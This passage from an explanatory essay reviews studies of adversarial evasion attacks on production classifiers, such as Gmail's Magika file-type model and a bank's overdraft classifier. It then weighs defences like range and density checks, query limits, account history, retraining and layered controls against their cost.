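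In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested Gmail with Google's permission. Gmail uses a classifier called Magika to identify an attachment's file type, then chooses a malware scanner suited to that type. By changing 13 bytes, the researchers made Magika misidentify 90% of files, which then go to the wrong scanner. The altered files still worked and followed the rules of their formats.

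The 90% figure applies to Magika alone. To test the whole system, the researchers sent a malicious PDF to their own account, and it got past Gmail's other filters too. Google has since deployed a better-protected model. An attacker with ample resources succeeds against it only 20% of the time, even after changing 50 bytes.

Range limits would not stop this attack, because a byte in an ordinary file can have any of its 256 possible values. Validity rules would not stop it either, because it was designed to satisfy them. The tests did not measure how unusual the altered bytes were, so we do not know whether a density check would have caught the files.

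### A simulation at a bank

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) reports work with BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, on the classifier that decides whether its customers may overdraw their accounts. The classifier had processed over 400,000 requests in 30 months. It is a random forest, in which 500 decision trees vote on each request. The researchers assumed that an attacker could change 16 of its 46 features, because the bank controls the rest.

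They tried three standard attacks and a genetic search with four goals: to change the decision, keep the changes to the input small, obtain a large overdraft and obey the bank's rules. They also ran the search without some of these goals. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Changed the decision | Also obeyed every rule | Also obtained over 1,000 currency units |
|---|---|---|---|
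| Attack designed for decision trees | 74.9% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, using a neural network copy | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, using a neural network copy | 80.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Genetic search, all four goals | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| Genetic search, ignoring the size of the changes | 31.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Genetic search, ignoring the amount | 18.8% | 18.8% | 0% |

The genetic searches started from 4,000 requests that the bank's classifier had correctly refused. The standard attacks started from every request it had classified correctly, so the two sets of rates are not strictly comparable. As in the benchmark tests on credit data, rules that blocked standard attacks did not stop an attack designed to satisfy them.

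When the full search succeeded, it raised the overdraft to the bank's maximum. A range limit set at that maximum would accept such a request. A density check that used the customer's history might well flag it, but Ghamizi and colleagues did not test one. An attacker could then ask for less, and the last row shows that the search could still get requests approved from 18.8% of starting points if the sums were small. A density check might therefore reduce the bank's losses considerably without reducing the number of successful attacks.

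The researchers then retrained the classifier on 4,000 of the altered requests and ran the search again from 4,000 new starting points, and the search failed every time. Retraining stopped this attack, but it might not stop a different one. The study doesn't report how many honest requests the retrained classifier refused.

These are simulations, and no customer is known to have tried anything similar. Still, *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) warns that the move to digital loan applications gives people more opportunities to manipulate a classifier's inputs.

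### Controls around the classifier

At the Luxembourg bank, staff review the requests that the classifier refuses and can overrule it. Approvals go through automatically, so nobody reviews the decisions an attacker wants. A filter that sent unusual approvals to staff would add a check that the bank lacks. It would add less at the phishing-detection company, where analysts already see the pages that the detector is unsure about.

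Query limits make it harder to search for a successful input. The bank attack took up to 8,000 trials to reach the maximum overdraft, so it would have to run on a copy of the classifier, like the genetic search in the benchmark tests. But limits have to be strict to stop skilled people. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. A limit of 1,000 queries would have stopped only one of them. The team that used the fewest queries took the most time. Its two members submitted their last entry after 42 days, while one person working alone finished in 12.

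Account history is harder to fake than a single form. Melo and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation* (2023) that fraud detectors often combine the details of a transaction with totals and averages from earlier ones. A thief with a stolen card can choose how much to spend today but can't change what the owner spent last year. History also makes a density check more informative. A £2,000 purchase is ordinary among all customers, but unusual on an account with no earlier purchase above £50.

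Retraining changes the classifier while the attacker is still studying it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that this makes evasion especially impractical against detectors that keep learning. A bank also eventually learns whether its customers repaid, and can use those results to correct its classifier.

Large systems combine many such controls. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences, which first look for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, and then for unusual behaviour. A classifier checks the content of a post only after these steps. An attacker whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer stopped it. The layers also share information, so a slightly suspicious account may face a stricter limit on how often it can post. This is good for security but makes the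 effect of any single layer hard to measure.

### What a check would add

If a payment company handles a million honest transactions a day and its density filter rejects 1% of them, the filter sends 10,000 honest transactions a day to review. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 833 hours, or an eight-hour day for 104 people. If 100 thieves also disguise their transactions that day and the filter catches 90 of them, reviewers find one attack in every 112 cases.

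The filter contributes even less if other controls would have caught some of the same attacks. Suppose account history and later reviews would have stopped 80 of the 90. The filter then prevents only ten more attacks and raises 1,000 false alarms for each one. If reviewing a false alarm costs £4, the filter saves money only when a successful attack costs the company more than £4,000 on average, even before counting the annoyance to honest customers.

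Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make a similar calculation for robust classifiers. Let $A$ be the ordinary classifier's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by making the classifier robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary classifier, that the robust one is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs, and that all mistakes cost the same. The robust classifier is then worthwhile only if

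$$z < pA$$

A classifier with 95% accuracy can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy to evasion if attacks make up 1% of inputs. With 100 attacks per million inputs, it can lose at most 0.0095 points, or about one extra mistake in every 10,500 decisions. Evasion can do much more damage when attacks cost far more than ordinary mistakes, as when a fraudster moves a loan abroad where the bank cannot recover it. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should first look for other ways to reduce the risk, such as redesigning the system around the classifier.

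Official guidance gives little support to input filters as a main defence. In its 2025 report, NIST shares Tramèr's doubts about detecting attacks and regards three defences as resilient: adversarial training, mathematical verification and randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Surveys of practitioners don't settle the question. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners about attacks on their systems and found nothing that predicted which organisations were exposed. The summary of a talk by Liaghati (2025), *MITRE ATLAS*, names recent malicious attacks on the computers that host AI systems and on the software around generative AI, but none that involved evading a classifier.

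No published field study appears to isolate the effect of a range or density check. A company could run such a study by letting the check flag transactions without blocking them or telling the reviewers. After a few months, it could count how many of the flagged transactions turned out to be frauds that every other control had missed. The count would still omit frauds that nobody discovered.
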